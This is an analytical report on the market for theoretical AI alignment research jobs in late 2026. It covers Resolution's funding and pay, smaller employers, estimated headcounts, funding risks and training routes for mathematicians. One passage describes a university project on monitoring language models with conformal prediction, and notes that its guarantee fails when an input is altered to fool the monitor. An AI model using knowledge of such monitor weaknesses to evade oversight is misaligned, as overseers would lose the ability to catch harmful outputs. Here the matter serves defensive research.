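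Resolution's founders plan to make assumptions about how neural network training behaves, prove guarantees that follow from those assumptions, and then try to change real training so that it comes closer to satisfying them. They do not aim to prove that neural networks are safe. Asymptotic guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms, but the founders think proving them for neural networks is out of reach. Even if real training came closer to satisfying the assumptions, they expect every proof to be about a simplified model, and they would still want experiments.

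Irving hopes to give AI companies results they can use. A theorist might describe an obstacle to some training method, then prove that one algorithm fails because of it and another does not. Experimenters at Resolution would test the proofs' predictions on small models, and a company could then try the better algorithm on its own systems. If researchers find only obstacles, Resolution wants to be able to say so loudly, which is one reason the founders didn't join a company.

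### The $160m grant

The founders set out to raise $100m to $150m. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, agreed to give them $160m. Of this, $108m is a base grant, and the other $52m depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs.

Resolution says it took six weeks to get from the first conversation to a confirmed grant. The Alignment Project accepted applications for six weeks and planned to make its decisions about two months later. It had 800 proposals to read and public money to account for, so the difference isn't surprising. The $160m grant is about 13 times what Transformer estimates the same philanthropist, the field's largest donor, spent on all technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Within two years, the donor moved from making many small grants in this area to making a single very large one.

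Resolution's dependence on Coefficient Giving concentrates the risk for theorists. If Coefficient Giving were disappointed with Resolution, dozens of posts would be in doubt at once, whereas the 60 Alignment Project grants go to many institutions, and a bad decision at one of them affects a few people. The conditional part of Resolution's grant could add pressure to hire quickly, though that should help applicants in the short run.

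The money is for both people and computing. Resolution wants to spend heavily on AI systems that help with research and on small and medium-sized experiments, but it doesn't plan to train large models. The founders said at the launch that they would prepare to raise at least ten times as much if they could show that many lines of research can proceed in parallel. Most of that would presumably go to computing, so the number of jobs wouldn't grow tenfold.

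The base grant also includes a small budget for grants to other organisations. Resolution will use it for alignment research and for shared facilities that the field depends on. In June the founders had said only that they might explore making such grants.

### Pay and who can get a job

Resolution pays well above what universities and most nonprofits offer, though it won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Its September job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, gives five salary levels for staff in Berkeley. *Research Engineer*, on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, lists the same figures for engineers and lower ones for remote work.

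| Level | In person | Remote (engineers) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $236,000 | $141,000 |
| 4 | $346,000 | $208,000 |
| 5 | $451,000 | $270,000 |
| 6 | $670,000 | $402,000 |
| 7 | $930,000 | $738,000 |

Since philosophers and engineers are on the same scale, mathematicians probably are too. A researcher who can take a well-defined project from start to finish would usually join at level 3 or 4. Someone who can lead a larger and vaguer area would start at level 5, which pays more than the top of the range ARC advertised in 2023. Resolution keeps the highest levels for exceptional candidates.

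If Resolution had 60 staff earning the level 4 salary on average, salaries would cost about $21m a year, or nearly a fifth of the base grant. Resolution could afford that for several years, but not if it also spent tens of millions of dollars a year on computing.

Except at the highest level, Resolution pays remote engineers 60 per cent of what it pays those in the office. It has researchers in London and Melbourne, but it considers remote applicants for engineering jobs only in exceptional cases, and the philosophy job is in Berkeley. It can sponsor visas. The Alignment Project let theorists in places like Edinburgh or Toronto stay in their departments and keep their students, whereas Resolution will often ask them to move to California.

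According to Resolution's philosophy advertisement, applicants need a doctorate in a relevant field, which can be mathematics, or a record of rigorous research. Those who haven't published on alignment can apply but must explain why they are changing subjects. Selection involves an interview, a paid, timed work test, a conversation with senior researchers, and references.

This fits the founders' policy of not recruiting people who still need a lot of mentoring, though they have some flexibility in practice. Senior philosophers may supervise or mentor junior colleagues, and a recent PhD graduate who can work independently could qualify for level 3. But many mathematicians need two years of guidance after their doctorates to find good problems, and they would have to get that guidance elsewhere.

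The founders argue that healthy sciences depend on contact between generations, and that new ideas will become more valuable if AI systems can do more of the routine research. But they have left the training of younger theorists to universities, fellowships and other nonprofits. That is reasonable for people who expect superintelligence in two or three years, because a student who starts now might not be ready in time. If superintelligence takes ten years, Resolution will eventually need younger theorists, and nobody will have trained them.

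### A group of small teams

Resolution is trying to keep the advantages of small research groups while raising money as a large organisation. Its research directors control the hiring, direction and culture of their areas. The founders wanted the list of areas to depend on which directors they could attract, so a senior theorist with a distinctive agenda could propose a new team instead of fitting into an existing one.

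At least two new teams have followed. The philosophy team was still developing its research agenda when it advertised in September, so its first members could help choose the problems. Some of these problems are close to theoretical alignment research, such as determining which of several meanings of "honesty" a model has learned and which one it should learn.

The other new team, which works on agent foundations, announced its arrival in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. Its members were excited to join so many people who share their love of theory, but they worried about Resolution's plans to automate research, since better tools for alignment research could also speed up AI development in general. Their best guess was that Resolution would make good use of existing AI capabilities and avoid research that might improve general-purpose ones. They didn't want their joining to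 be taken as a moral or technical endorsement of everything else Resolution does.

It is encouraging that a new team could say this publicly. If the directors are independent, Resolution could offer theorists several kinds of job, and a failure in one area needn't end the others. But the teams share a chief scientist and a funder, so moving to another team wouldn't help a theorist who fell out with Irving or worked on a subject that Coefficient Giving no longer believed in.

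### New posts and people who moved

Resolution originally aimed to have 40 to 80 staff in two years, but it soon hoped to grow much faster. When it had nearly 30, *Operations Staff*, a job listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, described it as growing to more than 60 in six months. That figure is a plan, and it may not be exact because the board uses AI to write its job summaries. Resolution does not appear to have published a headcount for the autumn.

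Many of the first 30 people, including all seven founders, already had jobs in alignment. Timaeus's researchers were working on singular learning theory before the merger, and most of them presumably still are, with better pay and more computing power. The agent foundations team seems to have arrived as a group, so at least some of its members had probably been doing similar work elsewhere. These moves may improve the research, but they add few theorists to the field.

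The move from UK AISI is harder to classify. If UK AISI replaces the people who left, the field gains the posts Resolution gave them. If it lets the alignment team shrink, posts have moved from a public employer to a private one.

Most of the clearly new posts aren't for mathematicians. Resolution has advertised for philosophers, engineers, security specialists and operations staff. It also invites theorists to apply as research scientists, and new jobs for mathematicians would be among those posts. Growing from 30 staff to 60 would create about 30 posts that didn't exist in the summer. If a third went to theorists, that would be ten, which is twice the number of full-time researchers at ARC but far fewer than the headline figure suggests.

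Van Roy, Duchi, Bergemann and Morris, who all have Alignment Project grants, were professors with secure posts before they applied, and Van Roy is involved in two of the projects. The grants will pay for some of their attention, which may be very valuable, but the only new positions will be for any postdoctoral researchers and students they hire. Some of those hires will be looking for their next job in about 2028. By then they should have the research experience that Resolution asks for, and could apply there if it is still hiring.

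## How many positions there are, who pays for them and until when

In late 2026, employers and grants pay for roughly 50 to 180 full-time equivalents (FTE) of theoretical alignment research, and 100 is a reasonable guess. The range is wide because nobody publishes a list of alignment theorists, and many of them work at universities on grants whose staffing isn't public. Resolution, ARC and the two British programmes account for about two-thirds of the total. The rest are at small nonprofits, on other university grants or at AI companies.

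### The smaller employers

Simplex studies how neural networks store and update information. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be ordinary or two-headed. After one toss lands heads, the chance that it is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A second head raises it to 4/5 and a third to 8/9. Predicting the next toss as well as possible requires updating this probability after each toss. With three possible coins, there are three probabilities that add up to one, so each set of them can be drawn as a point in a triangle. According to Simplex's job advertisement *Research Scientist* (2026), the internal activity of networks of the kind behind chatbots forms the shapes that this updating predicts, even when the networks are trained only to predict the next item in a sequence.

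The Astera Institute, a research organisation in California with an endowment of more than $3bn, employs Simplex's researchers. A senior post pays $180,000 to $400,000 a year, according to Astera's *Senior Research Scientist*, so Simplex can match ARC's published range. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put Simplex at 2 FTE in September 2025. By March 2026 it had a second team in London, a group that tries to find flaws in Simplex's theory, and at least two openings. It probably now has four to ten researchers, though they all do experiments as well as mathematics.

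Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, looks for mathematical models of the data that networks learn from. Its current model comes from percolation theory, which studies how clusters form when links between points appear at random. If real data have a similar structure, with small clusters that resemble large ones, theorists might be able to predict what a network will learn from the data. The group's *Research Scientists* lists pay of $100,000 to $250,000 for full-time remote jobs that started in July 2026. Some of its other openings were much shorter, including temporary ones in the spring for researchers to help finish papers in time for a machine learning conference.

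Principia is a newer organisation in London. Andrew Saxe leads its work on models of learning simple enough for theorists to solve on paper, which it hopes will explain how larger networks behave. It began by looking for two or three research fellows on six-month contracts, which it might extend if it had the money. Principia's *Research Fellow* lists pay of $40,000 to $50,000 for the six months, which is good for a postdoctoral researcher in London, but not if the fellow has to find another job by the autumn. By June 2026 it also wanted full-time staff, and Principia's *Senior Research Scientists* describes posts for people who would choose their own research directions and mentor others.

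LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit in Montreal, is much larger but employs few theorists. Its *Mathematical Scientist for AI Safety Research* describes one post for someone with a doctorate, who would work with Bengio on proving limits on the probability that an AI system does harm. The proofs would have to hold with finite data and computing, which makes them harder than proofs of asymptotic guarantees but more useful, because no model is trained on unlimited data.

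LawZero had 15 staff when it launched in June 2025. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that it had roughly 40 a year later and that its executive director could see it reaching 100 within another year. Most of the growth will presumably be in engineering, since LawZero wants to build a tool that companies can attach to their own models. If 5 to 20 per cent of the roughly 40 staff do mainly theoretical work, that is two to eight people.

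Timaeus, a small theory group, grew quickly even before Resolution existed. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists it with 8 FTE. By spring 2026 it had about 20 people, and it advertised for three more research scientists and an engineer (Timaeus, 2026). One of the three types of scientist it wanted was a theorist, ideally with a doctorate in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science. Its staff already included people trained in algebraic geometry and information theory. Timaeus offered $70,000 to $140,000 in 2025 and $80,000 to $200,000 a year later. Resolution's advertised pay for research engineers in Berkeley starts at $236,000, so some people may have received a large pay rise for continuing the same research.

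Some agent foundations researchers have regrouped at Resolution. Abram Demski, who was looking for a grant after MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, now works there with Jeremy Gillen, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. According to *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, they intend to continue in the spirit of MIRI's old team, recruit more experienced researchers soon and hire junior ones later. Dovetail, CORAL and Orthogonal together have about 8 FTE. CORAL is Vanessa Kosoy's group, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that 3 FTE work on her research agenda.

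University posts are harder to find because they look like any other postdoctoral job. UCL's *Research Fellow* is a two-year post on the theory of deep networks, using applied mathematics and statistical physics to study questions such as why safety training sometimes fails. The salary is £45,103 to £52,586, and UCL may add an allowance of up to £5,000 a year. OpenAI funded the post through UK AISI's Alignment Project. Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden is hiring more fellows for the same research project.

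Coefficient Giving also funds university researchers directly. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it funded a post on monitoring language models, which King's College London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate/Fellow* (2025) advertised at £45,031 to £58,426. The project uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives guarantees without assuming much about the model. Suppose a monitor gives each input a danger score and raises an alarm only when the score is above the highest of 99 harmless examples. A new harmless input from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to hundredth, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 100. The guarantee no longer holds if someone has altered the input to fool the monitor, and the project aims for monitors that are "verifiably robust".

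### The AI companies

The largest AI companies hire many alignment researchers but don't seem to advertise separate jobs for theorists. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offers £250,000 to £270,000, about five times what UCL pays, to people who want to "build and run elegant and thorough machine learning experiments". OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* covers methods for making AI follow people's intentions, focusing on risks that OpenAI can quantify.

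Google DeepMind is the most open of the three to different kinds of applicants. Its safety team says it isn't looking for any one type of person, so a theorist could apply. It uses the general title "member of technical staff", though it expects some people to be closer to engineers and others to scientists. Google also funds some research on debate, and the *Shallow review* lists Jonah Brown-Cohen, who led the work on the prover-estimator theorem, among the people in that area.

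So the companies employ some theorists, but there is no job market for theory at these companies. Irving says the companies do hardly any theory, and a mathematician who joins one may end up running experiments. A guess of 2 to 10 FTE across all the companies allows for a few people like Brown-Cohen and mathematicians such as Tsimerman, who has joined OpenAI but may not spend his time on proofs.

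### From grants to people

A grant pays for fewer researchers than its total suggests. The midpoint of UCL's salary range is about £49,000, but the university also has to pay pension contributions, national insurance, and a share of its building and administration costs, and it passes most of this on to the funder. As a rough rule, the full cost is twice the salary, so a researcher costs about £100,000 a year.

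ARIA's £3.5m for the first year of theory averages about £159,000 for each of the 22 projects, enough for roughly one and a half researcher-years. Projects often got less time than that, spread over more people, since professors cost more than postdoctoral researchers and the £3.5m included VAT. ARIA's £1.9m budget for the second year would pay for at most about 19 researchers.

The Alignment Project's £27m for 60 projects averages £450,000 each, or four and a half researcher-years. (Resolution, whose founders include people who ran the fund, puts its size at £30m, which would raise the average to £500,000.) A typical grant could pay two postdoctoral researchers for two years, with a little left for the professor's time and travel. If every grant were spent this way, the fund would support 120 people, though most would probably not be theorists. Experimental projects also spend some of their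 money on computing rather than researchers.

Salaries at Resolution are much higher. The same £450,000, or around $600,000, would pay one researcher on the level 4 salary of $346,000 for less than two years, even before overheads. A funder who wanted as many theorists as possible would give the money to universities. Resolution is betting that a few people working together, with plenty of computing power, will achieve more.

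### The count

The table estimates how many FTE of theoretical research each employer or programme is paying for in December 2026. The low figures count only people for whom there is reasonably good evidence. The high figures assume that employers have filled most of their posts and that a generous share of the work is theoretical.

| Employer or programme | Kind of position | FTE, low to high | Main funder | When the money ends |
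|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Salaried | 12–30 | Coefficient Giving | Perhaps early 2029 |
| ARC | Salaried, plus visitors | 5–8 | Several donors; a UK AISI grant | No public date |
| ARIA theory projects | Grant-funded | 6–19 | British government | Late 2027 at the latest |
| Alignment Project theory grants | Grant-funded | 14–58 | British government, OpenAI and others | Mostly 2028 |
| UK AISI's own theorists | Salaried | 0–6 | British government | No public date |
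| Simplex | Salaried | 4–10 | Astera Institute | No fixed end |
| LawZero | Salaried | 2–8 | Several philanthropists | First $30m until about now |
| Principles of Intelligence | Salaried and temporary | 2–6 | Not clear | No public date |
| Principia | Six-month and full-time | 2–6 | Not clear | No public date |
| Dovetail, CORAL and Orthogonal | Mixed | 3–8 | Small grants | Varies |
| Other university posts | Grant-funded | 1–10 | Coefficient Giving and others | Varies |
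| AI companies | Salaried | 2–10 | The companies | No fixed end |
| Total | | 53–179 | | |

ARC's five full-time researchers are the only firm number in the table. ARC's high figure adds three visitors, the most it had at once in 2023. Resolution's low figure assumes that two-fifths of its 30 staff in the summer were theorists. Its high figure assumes that it has already reached its target of 60 staff and that half of them are theorists. The division between theorists and other staff is artificial, because Resolution's *Research Scientist* describes people who work on learning theory or complexity theory and also design experiments and help to automate research.

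The ARIA figures depend on how many of the projects are still running. If the 11 projects that ARIA marked as active in September each support one person half-time, they support about six FTE in total. The high figure of 19 FTE assumes that the whole second-year budget is spent on positions.

The Alignment Project is the largest source of uncertainty. The low figure counts a quarter of the 60 grants as theoretical, with one funded person each, and the high figure counts half, with two each. Both leave out the grant to ARC, whose staff are already in the table. If UK AISI published a list of who works on each project, the range for the whole field would shrink by about a third.

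Some people could still be counted twice. UK AISI funded Timaeus as well as ARC, so a researcher on a UK AISI grant might now be on Resolution's payroll. Dovetail has received money from ARIA. A professor who splits their time among grants from several funders may be counted under each. The number of UK AISI's own staff is also uncertain. The *Shallow review* put UK AISI's work on asymptotic guarantees at 5 to 10 FTE in 2025, but at least four members of the alignment team have since moved to Resolution, so anywhere from zero to six could remain.

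The count leaves out ARIA's cybersecurity teams, because they will mainly verify ordinary software. It also leaves out the engineers who build ARIA's mathematical tools, doctoral students not funded by the Alignment Project or ARIA, and short training programmes such as the three-month Iliad Fellowship in London. Including all of these might add several dozen people, but few would have what most mathematicians would call a job in alignment theory.

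The *Shallow review*, an independent source, gives a similar result. Its FTE estimates for eight of the research agendas it classes as theory add up to between 14 and 73. Adding three areas that mix theory with other work (provable safety, the study of how models change during training, and the kind of geometry Simplex studies) raises the range to between 44 and 273. The review covers 2025, before Resolution opened, and it also counts some people twice. Demski, for example, appears under both agent foundations and the study of how an AI system could modify itself without changing its goals. Still, these estimates would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the world has only 20 alignment theorists, or that it has 500.

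### Theorists as a share of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has the best recent count of technical AI safety researchers. One version gives 620 full-time equivalents in September 2025 but lists an organisation twice, and another gives 604. The number had been growing by about 21 per cent a year. At that rate, it would reach around 770 by December 2026.

That figure is probably too low. One commenter noticed that each revision raised the figures for earlier years, because each new count found people who had already been working in the field for some time. The commenter suggested that, if this pattern continues, the true current figure could be 50 to 100 per cent higher. Another commenter, an academic, pointed out that many university researchers work on safety without belonging to a self-described AI safety group. Several readers thought the numbers for the AI companies were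 also too low, though the count can't have missed thousands of people there. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on safety at the companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Raising 770 by 50 to 100 per cent gives about 1,150 to 1,540 technical researchers. If 100 of them are theorists, theorists make up 6 to 9 per cent of the field. Using the low and high totals instead would give 3 to 16 per cent.

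The 2023 count of 22 FTE at theory organisations left out university researchers and mixed groups such as Simplex. The fairest comparison is with Resolution, ARC, Dovetail, CORAL and Orthogonal, which now employ about 20 to 46 theorists in total. The number of theorists at organisations devoted to theory has therefore at most roughly doubled, and it may not have grown at all, since MIRI's ten posts have gone. Most of the additional positions are on fixed-term university grants or at organisations that also do experiments or engineering.

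The total is also small compared with the number of people training for the field. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Even by the high count, there are positions for fewer than one in ten of them, and most of those positions are already filled, though few of the fellows want to be theorists.

### Who could withdraw the money

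British public bodies and Coefficient Giving support about three-fifths of the positions on either the low or the high count. The British bodies run ARIA, the Alignment Project and UK AISI, which together account for 38 per cent of the low count and 46 per cent of the high one, though OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. Coefficient Giving pays for everyone at Resolution, which is another 17 to 23 per cent. If both funders stopped paying, between 21 and 66 theorists would be left, and the lower figure is close to the size of the field in 2023.

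That probably understates the importance of Coefficient Giving, which also funded Timaeus, the King's College London post and, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), part of LawZero's first $30m. Its share of the money is even larger than its share of the jobs. At about $1.30 to the pound, Resolution's $108m base grant is worth £83m, compared with £27m for the whole Alignment Project and £5.4m for two years of ARIA's theory projects. Coefficient Giving therefore provides more than 70 per cent of the combined money, even without the $52m that Resolution will receive if hiring goes well.

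The British government and Coefficient Giving are independent of each other and could stop funding for different reasons. A new minister could decide that alignment theory isn't a good use of public money. A philanthropist might conclude that theory won't be ready in time, which is roughly what MIRI decided in 2023 when it gave priority to policy. Some theorists share that worry. Gillen, who wrote *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, thinks most AI safety work, including his own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that slowing the race to build it is generally more important than technical research. Someone who agreed with him could reasonably want to fund campaigners instead.

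Simplex looks like the safest employer. Its funder, Astera, could spend $120m a year by drawing 4 per cent of its endowment, and ten researchers at $300,000 each would cost $3m. Astera has other projects and could lose interest in this one, but it doesn't need to persuade a donor or a minister to renew its funding every two years. The AI companies can also afford to keep their few theorists for as long as they want them.

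### What ends, and what might replace it

ARIA's theory projects have to finish by late 2027, when Safeguarded AI is due to end. They account for about a tenth of the positions on either count. The larger loss is likely in 2028, when two-year posts under the Alignment Project, such as the one at UCL, start to expire. By the end of that year, current funding will have ended for about two-fifths of the positions in the table, or about 20 people on the low count and 77 on the high one.

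Neither British programme has promised those researchers anything after their posts end. Resolution's planned growth might create about ten places for theorists, enough for half of those whose posts end on the low count, or about one in eight on the high count. The professors will keep their jobs, but the postdoctoral researchers will need new ones, and many could return to their previous research.

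Resolution's own money should last somewhat longer. If it spends $21m a year on salaries for 60 staff and another $21m on computing, offices and everything else, the base grant would last about two and a half years, until early 2029, and the conditional $52m would add another 15 months. Much heavier spending on AI systems would shorten this considerably. A mathematician who joined in early 2027 could reasonably expect at least two years' pay but couldn't count on five.

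LawZero is nearing the end of its first budget. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Bengio expected the initial $30m to last about 18 months, or until around December 2026. That is $20m a year for an organisation with 15 staff, so Bengio must have allowed for a lot of hiring or computing. By July 2026, LawZero's backers included the Gates Foundation and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and Patriquin reported that its director was also seeking money from the Canadian government. That support would give theorists a public funder outside Britain, though most of the money would go to engineers and computers.

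Funding could change most if people who have become rich from AI start to pay for theory. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources, possibly including the OpenAI Foundation and donors with Anthropic shares, once it can show that AI systems speed up its research. It mentioned no commitment from either group when it announced its grant. A grant from the OpenAI Foundation to ARC would be a little awkward because Christiano sits on the foundation's board.

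OpenAI the company has committed £5.6m to the Alignment Project. At £100,000 a researcher-year, that is enough to employ 28 people for two years. They would include experimenters as well as theorists, but the UCL job shows that some of the money is reaching theorists. Anthropic backs the same fund. These contributions are small compared with the sums Resolution hopes for.

A small share of that money would be enough to change theorists' situation. If 100 theorists cost an average of $250,000 a year each, including overheads, the whole field costs $25m a year, and a $500m donation could fund it for 20 years. Theory is expensive only when an organisation like Resolution also buys large amounts of computing, so a new donor who mainly wanted to keep theorists employed could do so quite cheaply by extending the university posts before they run out in 2028.

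## Whether newcomers can get in and theorists can move between employers

A mathematician can now get a month's training in alignment theory fairly easily, but a job afterwards is much harder to find. Iliad, which trains mathematicians for alignment research, accepted 16 of the 40 people who applied for its April 2026 course. ARC takes on about two researchers a year. Theorists who already have jobs in the field have changed employers fairly often, but usually with their colleagues and without changing subject.

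### Too few people to supervise beginners

In late 2025 MATS, the fellowship through which ARC recruits some of its visitors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies, and most worked on technical AI safety. Their main complaint was a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. One senior person can mentor only a few juniors before the quality suffers, so even a well-funded organisation may be unable to take on beginners.

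Employers therefore look for people who need very little supervision. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or that of a trusted colleague. Ordinary academic references count for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". This puts mathematicians from outside the field at a disadvantage, because a letter from a famous number theorist may count for less than one from a little-known alignment researcher who supervised the applicant for a few months. According to the interviewees, even a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish people who can do independent research from people who do well under close supervision.

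MATS didn't report separate results for theorists, and some of the skills employers wanted, such as navigating a large codebase, have little to do with theory. But the shortage of supervisors probably affects theory at least as badly. A mentor at ARC often spends two or three hours a week with each fellow. ARC has only five full-time researchers, so it can't train many people without giving up a lot of its own work.

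The study's predictions are more hopeful. Most technical employers currently prefer "iterators", who quickly run experiments on an established research agenda, but most expected "connectors", who create new research paradigms, to become more valuable within two years. Someone who invents a new way to formalise debate is a connector, but most people start out proving lemmas for somebody else's agenda, which is closer to an iterator's work. MATS also hadn't formally checked how well its previous report, from 2024, had predicted demand.

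*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which reviews about three years of evidence up to April 2026, reaches much the same conclusion about senior researchers. It relies partly on the MATS interviews, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. It reports that many fellowships accept under 3 per cent of applicants, a figure from the author's own research, which was still unpublished. The author thinks luck plays a large part in who gets in. Some programmes receive thousands of applications and can spend very little time on each, and even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. Despite the competition, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for.

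People who finish a fellowship seem to have good prospects. MATS reports that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10 per cent founded their own organisations, though the review's author suspects that less prestigious programmes do worse. These figures do not separate theorists from experimenters, who have many more employers to choose from. If theorists made up the same share of fellows as they do of the field, 6 to 9 per cent, about 120 to 225 theorists would finish fellowships in 2026. That estimate may be too high, because most fellowships train experimenters, but it is more than the roughly 100 theory positions that exist, nearly all of which are filled.

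### Resolution's applicants

Resolution is the employer most likely to have room for these people. But in a 2026 online discussion, a mathematician moving from a mathematical physics postdoc to AI safety wrote that Resolution's learning theory team had stopped taking applications. The commenter said the team had more applicants than it could handle, and that Resolution was using its hiring managers' time to build up less developed teams.

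This is one person's account, and Resolution does not appear to have announced a pause. The account has some indirect support, as Resolution was recruiting in September for its philosophy team, which was so new that it was still choosing its research questions. But Resolution invited theorists to apply when it announced its grant, and in November its general advertisement for research scientists on the EA Opportunities Board, a job site run by the effective altruism movement, still mentioned learning theory. A general advertisement can stay up while one team ignores new applications, so the commenter could well be right.

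If so, the problem isn't a lack of interest or money. Because learning theory was Timaeus's subject, it is one of the areas where Resolution has the most senior staff, but even there nobody had time to consider more applicants. A newcomer might do better to apply to a team that is just starting, though a new team may not want a mathematician.

The mathematician who started the discussion mainly wanted to persuade colleagues not to join AI companies without thinking about the risks. Bringing any of them into alignment research was "much more of a stretch goal". Another participant had just posted more than 100 pages of open problems for mathematicians online, which AI systems had generated while helping with a survey of the subject. Anyone can work on these problems without being hired, but the work is unpaid.

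### The routes in

Iliad's course, the Intensive, is the easiest paid route for someone who knows mathematics but has never worked on alignment. It usually lasts four weeks, with about six and a half hours of teaching and exercises a day, and comes with $5,000 for travel and housing. One prospective applicant, who had taken courses in calculus and probability and studied linear algebra and real analysis independently, asked whether that was enough. Iliad replied that it probably would have been in April, but that it couldn't promise the same for later rounds.

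Iliad planned to run the course every second month, but then scheduled one for each month from August to November, with places going to the applicants it judged strongest at mathematics (Iliad, 2026). That makes six courses in 2026. If each has between 16 and 30 students (30 is the largest size Iliad mentioned in the spring), roughly 100 to 180 people will have taken the course this year.

The next step is the Iliad Fellowship, in which people work on a research project with a mentor. Getting in is hard without either substantial research experience in a mathematical subject or a good performance on the Intensive. Iliad (2026) gave the number and quality of applicants as a reason for adding three groups of fellows, starting in October, November and December, to the one already due to start in September. The new fellowships last 11 or 14 weeks and take place in London or the San Francisco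 Bay Area.

What happens after that is less clear. A three-month mathematics fellowship in London that started in September offered people with doctorates $6,000 a month and help raising money from donors for another 6 to 24 months, according to the EA Opportunities Board. This improves on the six-week residency in EA Opportunities Board's *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* (2025), but a fellow who succeeds will still have only a grant. Iliad does not appear to have published where its students and fellows went next. The April students finished about seven months ago, so we couldn't tell much yet from even a complete record about whether people stay.

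Iliad also runs a conference, first held in 2024. Iliad (2026) planned the third for August in Berkeley, with 150 to 200 people, which is probably more than the number of paid alignment theorists in the world. Tickets were free, and any attendee could propose a session. Employers rely heavily on personal knowledge, so a week of talking to them may help a newcomer more than another publication. The physicist who spent two weeks at ARC in 2025 got there after meeting Winer at a workshop.

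MATS is a more direct route to a particular employer. Fellows in its ARC stream might design an estimation algorithm or look for a counterexample to someone else's, and many work on several projects. Few other streams are theoretical. In the selection MATS displays with ARC's, the label "empirical" appears eight times and "theory" twice.

| Route | Length | Who gets in | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
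| Iliad Intensive | 3–4 weeks | 16 of 40 applicants in April 2026 | The Iliad Fellowship |
| Iliad Fellowship | 11–14 weeks | People with research experience or a good record on the Intensive | A grant or a job, but no published record |
| MATS with ARC | A fixed-term fellowship | Strong undergraduates and above | Possibly a job at ARC by September 2027 |
| Visit to ARC | Usually 10 weeks | People with a strong theoretical background | In 2023, ARC expected to make offers to about half |
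| University postdoc | 1–2 years | People with doctorates | Another postdoc, or a job elsewhere |

Universities probably offer the most jobs to newcomers. The Alignment Project's theory grants could pay for dozens of postdoctoral researchers, and professors hire them in the usual academic way, so applicants from outside alignment can use the references that alignment organisations tend to discount. The posts are short. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at UC Berkeley (2026) advertised a one-year post for an assistant research scientist, which it would extend only if the researcher did well and the funding continued. But a year or two is much longer than a fellowship, and gives alignment researchers more time to get to know the newcomer's work.

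Resolution might eventually provide something similar. It doesn't currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, but in June it said it was talking to several organisations that focus on training alignment theorists. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* lists "launching or revamping our grantmaking or Fellows program" among the projects somebody could do with one of Resolution's founders. It isn't clear from this wording whether the programme already exists, and Resolution doesn't appear to have advertised one.

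For now, there are far more people in training than new jobs. Resolution's planned growth might create about ten posts for theorists, and ARC fills about two a year. Even if universities hired 30 new theory postdocs in a year, the total would be 42, compared with 100 to 180 people taking the Intensive alone. Some of those are students who will go back to their degrees, and others will find they prefer experiments. Many of the rest will compete with established mathematicians for the same few places.

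### Which skills employers share

The April syllabus of Iliad's course, which about 20 people helped write, is a useful guide to the mathematics that different employers have in common. It has separate days on singular learning theory, which the Timaeus researchers brought to Resolution; on computational mechanics, the theory behind Simplex's work; and on debate and agent foundations (Iliad, 2026). Another day, on proofs about neural networks, ends with ARC's agenda. Someone who finished the course could talk sensibly with researchers at Resolution, Simplex and ARC.

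Iliad's course tries to cover alignment broadly for mathematicians, but it has no day on category theory or on certificates for controllers and software. Most of the theory projects in ARIA's programme, the largest public one to fund mathematicians in the field, were on these subjects. Iliad may not have had anyone to teach them.

Employers that use some of the same mathematics may want different skills besides. ARC doesn't require experience with machine learning. Simplex wants people who can do rigorous mathematics and also "get their hands dirty with real models and data". In its last hiring round before the merger, Timaeus didn't ask for deep knowledge of singular learning theory, but its experimenters had to be good at programming neural networks. Programming matters even more at the AI companies. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* role involves designing and running experiments.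 A theorist who learns to run experiments on small networks will therefore have more employers to choose from than one who proves better theorems but can't program.

### Who has moved

Wilson Wu is the clearest example of a theorist who changed approaches. Before joining ARC, Wu worked on singular learning theory and on compact proofs, short proofs that a network performs at or above a stated level. ARC evidently didn't hold this work on other approaches against Wu.

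Most other moves are harder to interpret. At least 13 people have gone to Resolution from other alignment work: four from UK AISI, the four founders from Timaeus, and the five members of the agent foundations team. Nearly all seem to be continuing in the same subject. Resolution clearly valued their experience, but seven of the 13 founded it. If theorists have to set up an organisation to change jobs, only the most senior will be able to do it.

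When no such organisation exists, a theorist can wait years for another position. Abram Demski waited about two years between leaving MIRI and joining Resolution, and not many people can wait that long.

No category theorist from ARIA's programme appears to have moved to ARC or Resolution, and nobody appears to have moved between ARC and Resolution. Resolution is only about six months old, so this is weak evidence that such moves are impossible. The people who have left ARC since 2023 would be a better test. Robinson wants to continue ARC's research in London, but ARC's team page doesn't show where the others went. If two or three of them are now doing theory for other alignment groups, the field is more open to such moves than it looks.

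### A category theorist whose ARIA contract ends in 2027

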